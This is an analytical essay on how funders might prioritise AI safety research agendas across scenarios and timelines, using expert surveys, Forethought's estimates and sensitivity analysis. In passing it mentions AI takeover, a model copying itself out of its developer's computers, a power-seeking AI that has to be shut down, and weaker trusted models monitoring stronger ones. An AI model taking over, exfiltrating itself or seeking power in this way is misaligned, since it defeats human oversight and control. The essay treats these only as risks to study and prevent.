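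The importance scores depend heavily on how Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings. Participants rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions participants had seen. If one participant raised a rating from 4 to 5, the project's average would rise by at least 6.4 points, enough to move research on using AI to write more secure code from fifth place to first. If four people rate one project 4, 4, 4 and 4 and another 5, 5, 5 and 4, the second project's average is 19 percent higher on the original scale but almost eight times as high on the converted one. O'Brien and colleagues' method treats the difference as 19 percent. Neither scale is obviously right, because nobody asked the raters how many times more important a 5 is than a 4.

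Irregular sells red-teaming and audits, and specifications for both ranked near the top for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured such results. But Irregular's staff helped design the workshop, so these two results deserve more caution than the rest.

In both surveys, confidential computing and preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's computers look like important security work that is hard to advance with few resources. This agreement is better evidence than a project's exact place in either list, because the surveys used different methods and mostly different participants.

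### How consistently do researchers judge research?

Small samples are more of a problem when experts disagree about the merits of the same work, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that they often do. Ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged 135 research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four people scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

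Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of people outside that researcher's discussion pair. Before the discussions, these matched 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, they matched 49 percent of the time overall, but 68 percent of the time when the first researcher reported strong confidence. Those confident judgments made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

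Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83 percent, but covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

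In the recorded discussions, 17 percent of disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. Another 23 percent arose because people had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and 21 percent because they rated importance, tractability and novelty differently or combined them differently. Clearer proposals would deal with the misreadings, and separate scores for each factor would at least show where people still disagree.

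These figures may overstate how much researchers would disagree about whole agendas. The proposals came from one model and had already passed several rounds of filtering, so they probably differed less in quality than, for example, conflict research and alignment differ in neglectedness. Agreement among the researchers also wouldn't show that they were right, since ten people with similar training could share the same mistake and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

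The problem remains when researchers are asked for ratios instead of scores. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers how many times more valuable one piece of research was than another. Their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Individuals also contradicted themselves. For example, someone might value A at ten times B and B at ten times C, which implies that A is worth a hundred times C, but then value A at only twenty times C.

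Sempere used a similar method in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), asking six researchers, again including Leech and Yagudin, to compare the nine largest of those grants. Sempere thought the method suited quick evaluations and finding disagreements, but recommended explicit models of how a grant would have its effect for high-stakes decisions. Ratios have an advantage over agreement scales because people can see and correct contradictions like the one above.

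### Asking about more than one future

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) came closer to comparing scenarios. It reports a Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

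The study covered 24 risks, and between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they are, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

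With business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it was above 10 percent for five risks and at least 5 percent for all 24.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
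| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

The last column doesn't measure tractability, so competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, may not be the most tractable of the five risks even though it shows the largest fall. Saeri and colleagues didn't specify how much effort the mitigations would take, so the experts may have imagined a small programme for one risk and a huge one for another. Without knowing the amount of effort, we can't work out how much of a risk each doubling of effort would remove. Saeri and colleagues add that they didn't ask how tractable each risk is, and that a large fall may reflect a high starting point or mitigations already under way.

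The written comments are some help. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, presents several of them as views on tractability. One expert called power centralisation perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are also well placed to capture its benefits. This comment suggests that technical research alone wouldn't achieve much, but a funder couldn't use it to estimate what a campaign for stronger competition law would achieve.

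The probabilities may be too high because participants were specialists in AI risk and rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The rankings also depended on the question. Excessive reliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity, but eighth when every participant picked their three greatest concerns from the full list.

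The two scenarios also differ only in what people do about AI, but a funder choosing between conflict research and alignment needs to know how AI develops. The 24 risks included those from interactions between AI systems, which participants gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm with mitigations. Some participants may have been imagining one dominant system with a few weak rivals, and others several systems of similar power.

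#### Surveys of scenario probabilities

The older *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) did ask about different ways AI could develop. It was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of several explanations, including a takeover by a single superintelligent system, a gradual loss of human influence, deliberate misuse, and a war that AI had made worse. Respondents disagreed widely, no explanation was rated much more likely than the others, and most respondents had little confidence in their answers.

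Those probabilities can't go directly into the formula for an agenda's value, because they assume that a catastrophe has happened. Suppose unipolar and multipolar scenarios are equally likely, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent in the unipolar one and 5 percent in the multipolar one. Then 80 percent of catastrophes would happen in unipolar scenarios. Someone who used 80 percent instead of 50 percent as the probability of a unipolar scenario would overstate how likely it is, and would count its greater danger twice if the stakes already included it.

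A much larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve. For six of them, including the spread of false information and authoritarian control, more than half thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. Concern combines how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, and respondents didn't say how far research could improve it.

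None of these surveys collected separate tractability estimates for each scenario. Cotton-Barratt came closest in 2015 by collecting colleagues' guesses about how useful present-day work would be if human-level AI came early compared with late. However, those guesses covered AI safety as a whole and came from one institute.

Length is one obstacle to such a survey. Saeri and colleagues avoided splitting their 24 risks any further because participants already had so many ratings to give, and more than a quarter of the areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey received too few ratings. A narrower survey would be manageable, because a funder comparing conflict research with alignment in unipolar and multipolar scenarios needs only four tractability estimates from each person. Each question would have to specify the scenario, the problem and the increase in effort, and ask what share of the problem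 that increase would solve.

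## What does a full scenario-by-scenario estimate look like?

No survey has collected the inputs for a full estimate, but Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill of Forethought tried to supply some of them in January 2026, when they compared the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios. They assumed each date in turn was right and estimated how good the future would then be, so their results concern only leverage.

### Two ways to improve the future

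Taylor and MacAskill divide work on the future into two kinds, much as the model of surviving and flourishing does. One kind lowers the chance of an AI takeover. The other raises $K$, the value of the future if humanity avoids a takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. $K$ is 0 for a future only as good as one after a takeover, and 1 for the best achievable future.

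As in that model, each gain is multiplied by success with the other problem. Preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator then seizes the world, and wiser institutions achieve nothing if AI has already taken over. People who recommend concentrating on short timelines usually consider only how far they could lower takeover risk and overlook $K$, which may also vary with the date.

### Estimating the value of the future

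To estimate $K$, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in near-best futures, and that humanity is very unlikely to reach one unless it gets past four obstacles in the next century. Each probability below is conditional on humanity having avoided a takeover and got past the obstacles in the rows above.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
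|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
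| Product recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

A fifth factor is the chance of reaching a near-best future after getting past all four. They had no strong view on how this chance varies with the date, so they set it to 1 for every date. If it is constant, it doesn't affect comparisons between dates.

Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor gives China a 10, 30 and 50 percent chance of gaining decisive power over all other countries in the 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, and the United States 85, 55 and 35 percent. If China gains it, Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration at about 50 percent. If the United States does, the chance is 22, 10 and 7 percent, because slower progress and better preparation make a coup harder. For 2027, that gives

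$$0.10\times0.50+0.85\times0.22=0.237$$

or a 76 percent chance of avoiding it. The same calculation gives about 80 percent for 2035 and 73 percent for 2045, slightly below the 75 percent in the table. The 2035 scenario does best because coups in America have become less likely while China is still not the favourite.

These inputs also imply a probability that one country gains decisive power if there is no AI takeover. With Taylor's figures, it is 95 percent in the 2027 scenario and 85 percent in the other two. With MacAskill's, it is 90, 75 and 60 percent. The chance of a multipolar outcome is therefore 5 to 10 percent in the 2027 scenario and 15 to 40 percent in the 2045 one. The break-even probability in the invented comparison of AI conflict research with alignment was 7.6 percent, so a funder's choice between the two could depend on their view of timelines.

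The other catastrophes are mainly engineered pandemics and great-power war. They make little difference to the totals, although longer timelines leave more years for one to happen before advanced AI helps prevent it. Taylor thinks the risk of war may not rise or fall steadily with the speed of AI progress. One side might win a very fast race before the other realised it had a reason to fight, while a very slow race leaves time for treaties.

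"Good enough values" means that enough of the people with power have values that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about this, partly because MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people already sympathetic to broadly utilitarian views would qualify. Most of the nearly fivefold gap between their totals for 2027 comes from this row.

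The last row covers what could still go wrong among people with good enough values. They might commit to their current values too early, or AI-generated ideologies might corrupt those values. Groups with different values might also fail to make deals that would benefit them all, for instance because some use threats. AI conflict research could help here even if it didn't reduce takeover risk. If takeover has a 25 percent chance in the 2035 scenario, raising the last row by one percentage point would do as much good as lowering takeover risk by 1.4 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.8 on MacAskill's.

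### Checking the results

The printed products for 2045 don't match the rows above them. Taylor's rows multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, and MacAskill's to 0.042, not 0.043. With the correct products, a future without takeover is worth 1.75 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 scenario on Taylor's figures, rather than 1.93 times. On MacAskill's figures, it is worth 1.62 times as much, rather than 1.58. Forethought summarises the 2035 scenario's advantage as 55 to 90 percent, but 60 to 75 percent would be closer. The 2035 scenario still comes first for both Taylor and MacAskill, and MacAskill's 2027 and 2045 scenarios are almost tied.

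The comparison between 2027 and 2035 still holds after the check. Dividing the printed products gives 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 for Taylor and 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 for MacAskill (1.31 and 1.56 without rounding). If the two dates are equally likely, planning for 2027 therefore makes sense only if someone could remove at least 29 percent more risk there than in 2035 on Taylor's figures, or 54 percent more on MacAskill's.

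Those thresholds are easier to pass than they may seem, because the same proportional cut in risk removes more percentage points where the risk is higher. If takeover had a 40 percent chance in the 2027 scenario and a 25 percent chance in the 2035 one, cutting the risk by a tenth would remove 4 points in 2027 and 2.5 in 2035. The 2027 reduction is 60 percent larger, which is enough to pass both thresholds.

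Most of the 2035 scenario's lead also comes from the last two rows, which are the most speculative. Taylor describes the numbers in three of the four rows, including those two, as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about the last row. If the last two rows were the same in 2035 as in 2027, the lead would shrink to 4 percent in Taylor's estimate and 6 percent in MacAskill's.

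The estimate also depends on the assumption that a merely decent future is worth almost nothing. If futures that avoid a takeover but fall short of near-best are instead worth 0.3 on average, the 2035 scenario's lead over 2027 falls to 10 percent on Taylor's figures and 5 percent on MacAskill's. Someone who would be fairly satisfied with a decent future therefore has much less reason to care which date gives the highest $K$.

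Taylor and MacAskill aren't very confident in the order. They write that a slightly different model, or estimates made on a different day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. They initially expected longer timelines to come out best because short ones seem so chaotic, but they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely Chinese dominance becomes over time. They think the need to consider $K$ is more important than their numbers.

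### Adding tractability and neglectedness

All 24 probabilities in the table concern the value of the future without a takeover. Forethought discusses the default chance of takeover, and how far extra work could lower takeover risk or raise $K$ in each scenario, but gives no figures for these. Tractability, the input a funder most needs, therefore remains a matter of judgement.

The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2 to 6. Forethought counts this growth as a reason to expect a larger reduction in risk on longer timelines. That is true of the community as a whole, but the funder is deciding about one extra researcher, who adds less as the field grows.

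The earlier estimates of accumulated effort give a very rough measure of neglectedness. They imply that an extra researcher-year is worth about 3 to 12 times as much on a 2-year timeline as on a 10-year one. Those were the times remaining until the end of 2027 and 2035 when Taylor and MacAskill published their figures. After allowing for the higher $K$ in 2035, an extra researcher-year on takeover risk is worth about 2 to 9 times as much in the 2027 scenario, if a doubling of effort is equally productive in both. It would be worth more in the 2035 scenario only if a doubling achieved less than about half as much in 2027 as in 2035, using the low end of that range, or less than about a ninth as much, using the high end.

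A difference of half is easy to imagine if, as Forethought expects, progress at the critical stage is slower on longer timelines. One reason to expect this is that AI can improve software faster than it can improve chip designs or build more chip factories, and the fast improvements are likely to come first. Another is that if each advance is difficult, automation will take longer to arrive and progress after it will be slower. Slower progress gives developers more chance to use weaker, trusted models to monitor and restrain stronger ones.

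But research aimed at a distant scenario could also be less productive, because researchers have to guess what kind of AI they are preparing for. tlevin argues that such research is less valuable both because those guesses may be wrong and because more people will be working on the problem by then. Wrong guesses reduce the value of a master's degree less, since its holder can decide later how to use it.

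### Who should plan for which date?

For work against takeover, Forethought concludes that leverage is probably highest on timelines of 2 to 10 years. It considers the shorter end best for experienced people who can start immediately and the longer end best for funders. The advice to funders partly reflects the possibility of paying for AI systems to do research. Once a system can do a particular research job, a funder could pay for as many equally skilled copies as it could afford, without having to find and train people of varying ability. Slower progress would leave a longer period in which such systems are useful and still under human control, so money saved until then might achieve a great deal. Spending well on the 2027 scenario has also become harder since Taylor and MacAskill wrote, because only about a year remains.

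The value of some investments depends even more on timelines. Shares in today's leading AI companies are most useful to a safety funder if timelines are short, because a slump or a new competitor has less time to reduce their value. Backing a candidate for a junior political office, teaching high-school students about AI safety or helping to build a safety field in China takes many years to produce results.

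For work that improves futures without a takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for 2045, mainly because it expects takeover to be less likely on longer timelines. It acknowledges a good counterargument that today's approach to AI may be unusually safe, because current models acquire a detailed understanding of human values from human writing. A later approach might lack this advantage.

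The recommendation is weaker than the one for takeover work. Taylor and MacAskill couldn't tell whether people could raise $K$ by more on short timelines or long ones, so the recommendation rests on the chance of avoiding takeover, which has a limited effect. If that chance were 60 percent in the 2027 scenario and 80 percent in the 2045 one, the same improvement in $K$ would be worth a third more in 2045, and a difference in neglectedness could easily outweigh that.

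The better argument for 2045 is that hardly anyone knows yet what to do about these problems. Researchers have studied dangers such as AI-assisted coups in depth for only a few years. Waiting also has a drawback, because AI safety researchers currently have close ties to the leading companies and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese developer. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, suspected that improving the future is more neglected than ensuring survival but probably less tractable.

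### The case for short timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should plan for a wide range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. The AI safety community may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. For example, a book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The risk of being too late therefore lowers the book's expected value by only a fifth. Neglectedness is a further reason to do direct work now, and Ord thinks it sometimes matters more than the risk of being too late. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for timelines.

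Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt's reasons are that AI safety is neglected today, that work is easier to target when less of the world will have changed, and that people think better about a concrete, immediate problem. Greenblatt also thinks short timelines are riskier, and that extra work usually does more good where the risk is higher.

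They also disagree about the probabilities. In the reply, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 25 percent chance within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that his estimate for the end of 2028 had almost doubled, to a little under 30 percent. Ord's one in five is for a somewhat different milestone, AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and to double the pace of scientific and technological progress, but the gap is still large.

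Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI comes late, and work aimed at long timelines to be much less useful if AI comes early. This claim may matter more than the probabilities. Suppose short-timeline work is worth 3 if AI comes within five years, long-timeline work is worth 1 if it comes later, and neither helps in the other case. Short-timeline work is then better only when the probability of AI within five years exceeds 25 percent, so Ord and Greenblatt would choose differently.

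Now suppose that short-timeline work is still worth 0.8 if AI comes late, while long-timeline work is worth 0.3 if it comes early. The break-even probability falls to about 7 percent, so short-timeline work comes out ahead even on Ord's estimate. But Ord's essay gives a reason to doubt that short-timeline work would keep so much of its value. By 2035 the leading companies, the politics and the kind of AI could be different, and plans designed around today's world might no longer fit. How much this matters depends on the work, since a method for testing whether models deceive people is more likely to stay useful than a plan that relies on one company's executives.

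Greenblatt's claim about riskier scenarios holds only up to a point. On a logistic success curve, if the chance of survival is 90 percent on long timelines and 70 percent on short ones, the same increase in the log-odds of survival raises that chance more than twice as much on short timelines. If the chances are 50 and 20 percent, it raises the chance about a third less on short timelines.

This also explains two seemingly conflicting considerations in Delaney's list of reasons for choosing each date. People who think catastrophe is unlikely overall have reason to focus on short timelines, because much of the danger may lie there, and the typical catastrophe might happen at the 20th percentile of their timelines. People who think catastrophe is very likely have reason to focus on long timelines, because humanity may survive only if it has more time.

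Delaney's other arguments for focusing on short timelines include that the problem is neglected today and that people can predict the near future better. The arguments for focusing on longer timelines are that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later, and that some work, such as certain international agreements, has to happen in a fixed sequence that can't be rushed. AI policy may also be more tractable later if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen. Delaney thinks the arguments for short timelines are slightly stronger overall, but doesn't give numbers for any of the arguments.

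Even people who agree on the probabilities shouldn't all plan for the same timeline. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones. A reader of Delaney's post suggested extending this into a table, with specific projects as rows, timelines as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Ratings of high, medium and low would be enough to identify work that helps on almost every timeline. Delaney already thinks work on American government policy does.

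## How easily do errors change the ranking?

An agenda's estimated value comes from multiplying several rough figures, so it can be much further off than any one of them. Suppose a funder's estimates of a scenario's probability, stakes, tractability and researcher-years are each uncertain by a factor of 3. That means there is about a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between a third of the estimate and three times it (one standard deviation on a log scale). If the four errors are independent, they will usually cancel to some extent, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 9 rather than 81:

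$$\sqrt{4}\times\ln 3=\ln 9$$

Suppose one agenda looks five times better than another. Both estimates are uncertain by a factor of 9, which makes their ratio uncertain by a factor of about 22. The agenda that looks better then has about a 30 percent chance of being worse. To get that chance down to 5 percent, it would have to look more than 160 times better.

The comparison is more reliable if both agendas help in the same scenario and have the same stakes. An error in the scenario's probability or the stakes then changes both values by the same factor, so only errors in tractability and researcher-years can affect the order, and the chance of a wrong ranking falls to about 23 percent. This is a good reason to split the estimate, because someone who guesses each agenda's value as a single number can't tell which errors cancel. Splitting also lets a funder count researcher-years instead of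 guessing them. If the count is accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the chance of a wrong ranking falls to about 17 percent.

Splitting an estimate into parts can make it less accurate, because people sometimes judge the whole better. A grantmaker who has funded dozens of similar projects might compare two of them directly to within a factor of 4. A project that seemed five times better would then actually be worse only about 12 percent of the time. Nobody has that kind of experience with AI conflict research, because nobody has yet seen whether it prevents a war.

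### Rerunning the conflict example

In the invented example, conflict research was almost seven times as valuable as alignment. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the two to be equally valuable.

| Input | Original figure | Figure for a tie | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a multipolar scenario | 40% | 7.6% | 5.3 times lower |
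| Conflict research: researcher-years, multipolar | 200 | about 1,330 | 6.7 times higher |
| Conflict research: tractability, multipolar | 5% | 0.75% | 6.7 times lower |
| Alignment: tractability, unipolar | 4% | 32% | 8.1 times higher |
| Alignment: researcher-years, unipolar | 2,000 | about 250 | 8.1 times lower |
| Alignment: tractability, multipolar | 3% | 88% | 29 times higher |
| Conflict research: tractability, unipolar | 0% | none | an increase only widens the lead |
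| Stakes, if equal for both agendas | 100 | none | never matters |

The probability needs the smallest proportional change, but the researcher-years for conflict research are the likeliest to change enough. The figure of 200 covers only specialists. Suppose that including relevant work in game theory, political science and computer science raises the total in the multipolar scenario to 4,000 researcher-years. The leverage of conflict research there falls from 0.025 to 0.00125, which is only 0.0005 more than alignment's, and the break-even probability becomes

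$$p^*=\frac{0.002}{0.002+0.0005}=0.8$$

It was 7.6 percent before. A funder who puts the probability of a multipolar scenario between 20 and 80 percent should choose conflict research if they use the narrow count and alignment research if they use the wide one. At the original probability of 40 percent, alignment research is now three times as valuable as conflict research.

The wide count could also be misleading. Doubling 4,000 researcher-years adds twenty times as much work as doubling 200, so it should probably solve more than 5 percent of the problem. If it would solve 15 percent, the two agendas tie again. Much of the work in neighbouring fields may also do little to prevent wars between AI systems. If a researcher-year in those fields is worth less than about 30 percent of a specialist's, conflict research stays ahead. The funder therefore needs to know how much of the existing theory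 of bargaining would still apply to AI, and a few well-chosen experts could help answer that.

### Errors with a common cause

The calculation at the start assumed independent errors, but one person's guesses usually come from one view of the world. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the product of the four factors is uncertain by a factor of about 32 instead of 9. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it is uncertain by a factor of 81.

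Someone who expects AI progress to be very sudden might put the probability of a multipolar scenario at 10 percent instead of 40. They might also lower the tractability of conflict research from 5 percent to 2, expecting research done in advance to help less because the AI systems that matter will be so unfamiliar. In the original example, either change alone leaves conflict research ahead, but the two together put alignment ahead by almost two to one.

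Some shared errors don't change the ranking. For example, a person who is too optimistic about research in general will overrate the tractability of both agendas. A funder should look instead for errors that help one agenda and hurt the other, which they can do by filling in the whole table again as a sensible person with a different outlook would. They can also try another approach, such as asking what ten more researchers in each field would do over the next three years.

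### Why the best-looking agenda tends to disappoint

Even when estimates are unbiased, the estimate for the top-ranked agenda tends to be too high. An agenda can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, and usually both are partly true. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. In its simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by that much.

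The disappointment is smaller when the options really do differ. For options one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in a simulation.

| Gap between one option and the next, in standard deviations | Chance of picking the best | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
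| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These errors add, but the errors in an agenda's value multiply, so the effect is much larger there. If three agendas are equally good and each estimate is uncertain by a factor of 9, the one that looks best will typically appear about six times better than it is. With ten agendas, it will appear about 30 times better.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a view of how valuable such agendas usually are before looking at this one in particular. On a log scale, the correction is

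$$\text{corrected}=\text{prior}+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate}-\text{prior})$$

where $\tau$ is how widely the true values of agendas vary and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the estimate. Rougher estimates shrink more. If every estimate is equally rough and has the same prior, they all shrink in the same proportion and the order doesn't change.

The order can change when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose a typical agenda is worth 1, and true values vary by a factor of 3. A speculative agenda is estimated at 30, uncertain by a factor of 9, and a familiar one at 10, uncertain by a factor of 2. After the correction, the speculative agenda is worth about 2 and the familiar one about 5. (These are medians; the means, about 3 and 6, give the same order.) AI conflict research would probably shrink more than alignment, because its tractability is harder to judge and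 its headcount depends so much on how people are counted.

The correction works best when the prior can be estimated from past results. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reported that one form of it reduced bias in simulations and in real-world tests at Meta. AI safety funders have no comparable record of agendas whose true value they later learned. *The best cause will disappoint you* includes an argument that people can rarely make this adjustment sensibly by explicit calculation, even though rough estimates need it. Some critics go further and say that nobody should express this sort of uncertainty as precise probabilities. But leaving out the prior doesn't avoid the problem, because it amounts to assuming that a value of 30 is no more surprising than a value of 1. A funder can at least try two or three priors and be more suspicious of a high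 score that rests on very little evidence.

### How many scenarios are worth adding?

More detailed scenarios make it easier to say what would help in each one, but they need more guesses. With $A$ agendas and $S$ scenarios, a full table needs $S-1$ probabilities and $3AS$ estimates of stakes, tractability and researcher-years. With two agendas, two scenarios need 13 inputs. Combining polarity with three possible dates for advanced AI makes six scenarios, which need 41 inputs. Splitting each of those by whether alignment is easy, middling or hard makes 18 scenarios, which need 125.

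Someone with 40 hours for the whole exercise could spend about three hours on each of 13 inputs, but only 19 minutes on each of 125. Hurried guesses are more likely to come from the same general impression, so adding more of them doesn't average out their errors. Splitting a scenario is worthwhile if it would change the agendas' relative leverage a lot. Otherwise, the funder can leave the scenarios merged and spend the time on the inputs that could reverse the ranking.

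### Finding the inputs that matter

The table of ties is a sensitivity analysis that changes one input at a time. This is easy to do and to explain, but it misses the effect of combined errors. In the original conflict example, no single error by a factor of 3 reverses the order, but two such errors together often do. If there are 600 researcher-years of conflict research instead of 200, and tractability is 1.7 percent instead of 5 percent, alignment ranks higher.

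Joint sensitivity analysis changes several inputs at once, usually by drawing them at random thousands of times and recording how often each agenda ranks first. If the tractability and researcher-years of each agenda are uncertain by a factor of 3, alignment ranks above conflict research in about 19 percent of draws. The draws should reflect any correlations between inputs, or they will make the ranking look more secure than it is. Forethought's comparison of timelines would benefit from this test, since its authors thought estimates made on another day could have changed the order.

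Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs could change the decision, and value of information measures how much learning them would help. In its simplest form, value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning something, minus the expected value of choosing now. Suppose the funder thinks 200 and 4,000 are equally likely to be the right count. Conflict research is then worth 0.00525 per researcher-year on average and alignment 0.0015, so without learning more the funder picks conflict research. Learning the right count would let the funder switch to alignment if the answer is 4,000, which raises the expected value to 0.00575, a gain of about 10 percent.

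If the funder is 90 percent confident in 4,000, the two agendas are almost tied, at 0.00145 and 0.0015. Learning now whether that figure is right raises the expected value to 0.00235, a gain of more than half. On a grant that funds 20 researcher-years, the gain equals about 11 extra researcher-years of alignment work, so a few weeks of checking would be well worth it.

### Conditional trees

The same idea can help decide which questions about AI to forecast. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute looked for events that would most change people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that would raise or lower it. The researchers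 turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions.

After a quick filter, eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated the most promising questions. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, and the experts put it at about 17 percent. For the event in each question, they estimated how likely it was and what the risk would be if it happened. A question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer is expected to remove. The score is low if the event would hardly change the person's estimate of the risk or almost certainly won't happen.

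| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the danger | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI stops many people from using their money, voting or moving freely | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
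| By 2070, nobody has built an aligned general AI | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2030, there is an AI race with no dominant country or company | 0.26% | 0.37% |

The superforecasters also rated popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is fairly good evidence that asking people which events would change their minds works better than forecasting whatever is popular.

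The order of the individual questions is much less reliable, partly because the groups were small. One superforecaster scored the 2030 question about money and voting at 25 percent, because they thought the event very unlikely but would raise their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. The other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. The quick filter also predicted poorly which questions the experts would find informative. The researchers included one low-ranked question at random, about AI systems making purchases, and it came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

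Forecasting polarity could still help a funder, despite the low score for the AI race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent whether one AI system dominates or several compete, but it comes mainly from misalignment in the first case and from war in the second. Learning which case will happen wouldn't change the overall risk, so it would score zero in this study, yet it could decide which agenda to fund. A tree designed for the funder would end with the difference in value between conflict research and alignment research, and would be used to find the events that change that difference.

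### How energy researchers deal with disagreement

Governments face a similar choice when they divide research money between energy technologies, and analysts have studied that choice for longer. The analysts ask experts how much a technology would cost in future if its research received low, medium or high funding. They then use the answers in models of the energy system, the economy and the climate to find the set of investments (the portfolio) with the best expected result. The experts' estimates for each funding level serve roughly the same purpose as tractability estimates in AI safety.

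The preferred research portfolio changes with the climate scenario. In *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*, Anadón, Baker and Bosetti reviewed studies that compared looser and stricter climate targets. Under stricter targets, carbon capture and storage usually received a larger share of the research budget, while nuclear power's share usually stayed the same or fell. Advanced vehicles also received a larger share in the studies that included them. Technologies that add flexibility, such as storage that lets a grid use more wind and solar power, generally became more valuable.

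But the portfolio also changed when analysts kept the same target and used a different group of experts, model or decision rule. A change in ranking between scenarios may therefore be due as much to whose estimates were used as to the scenarios themselves.

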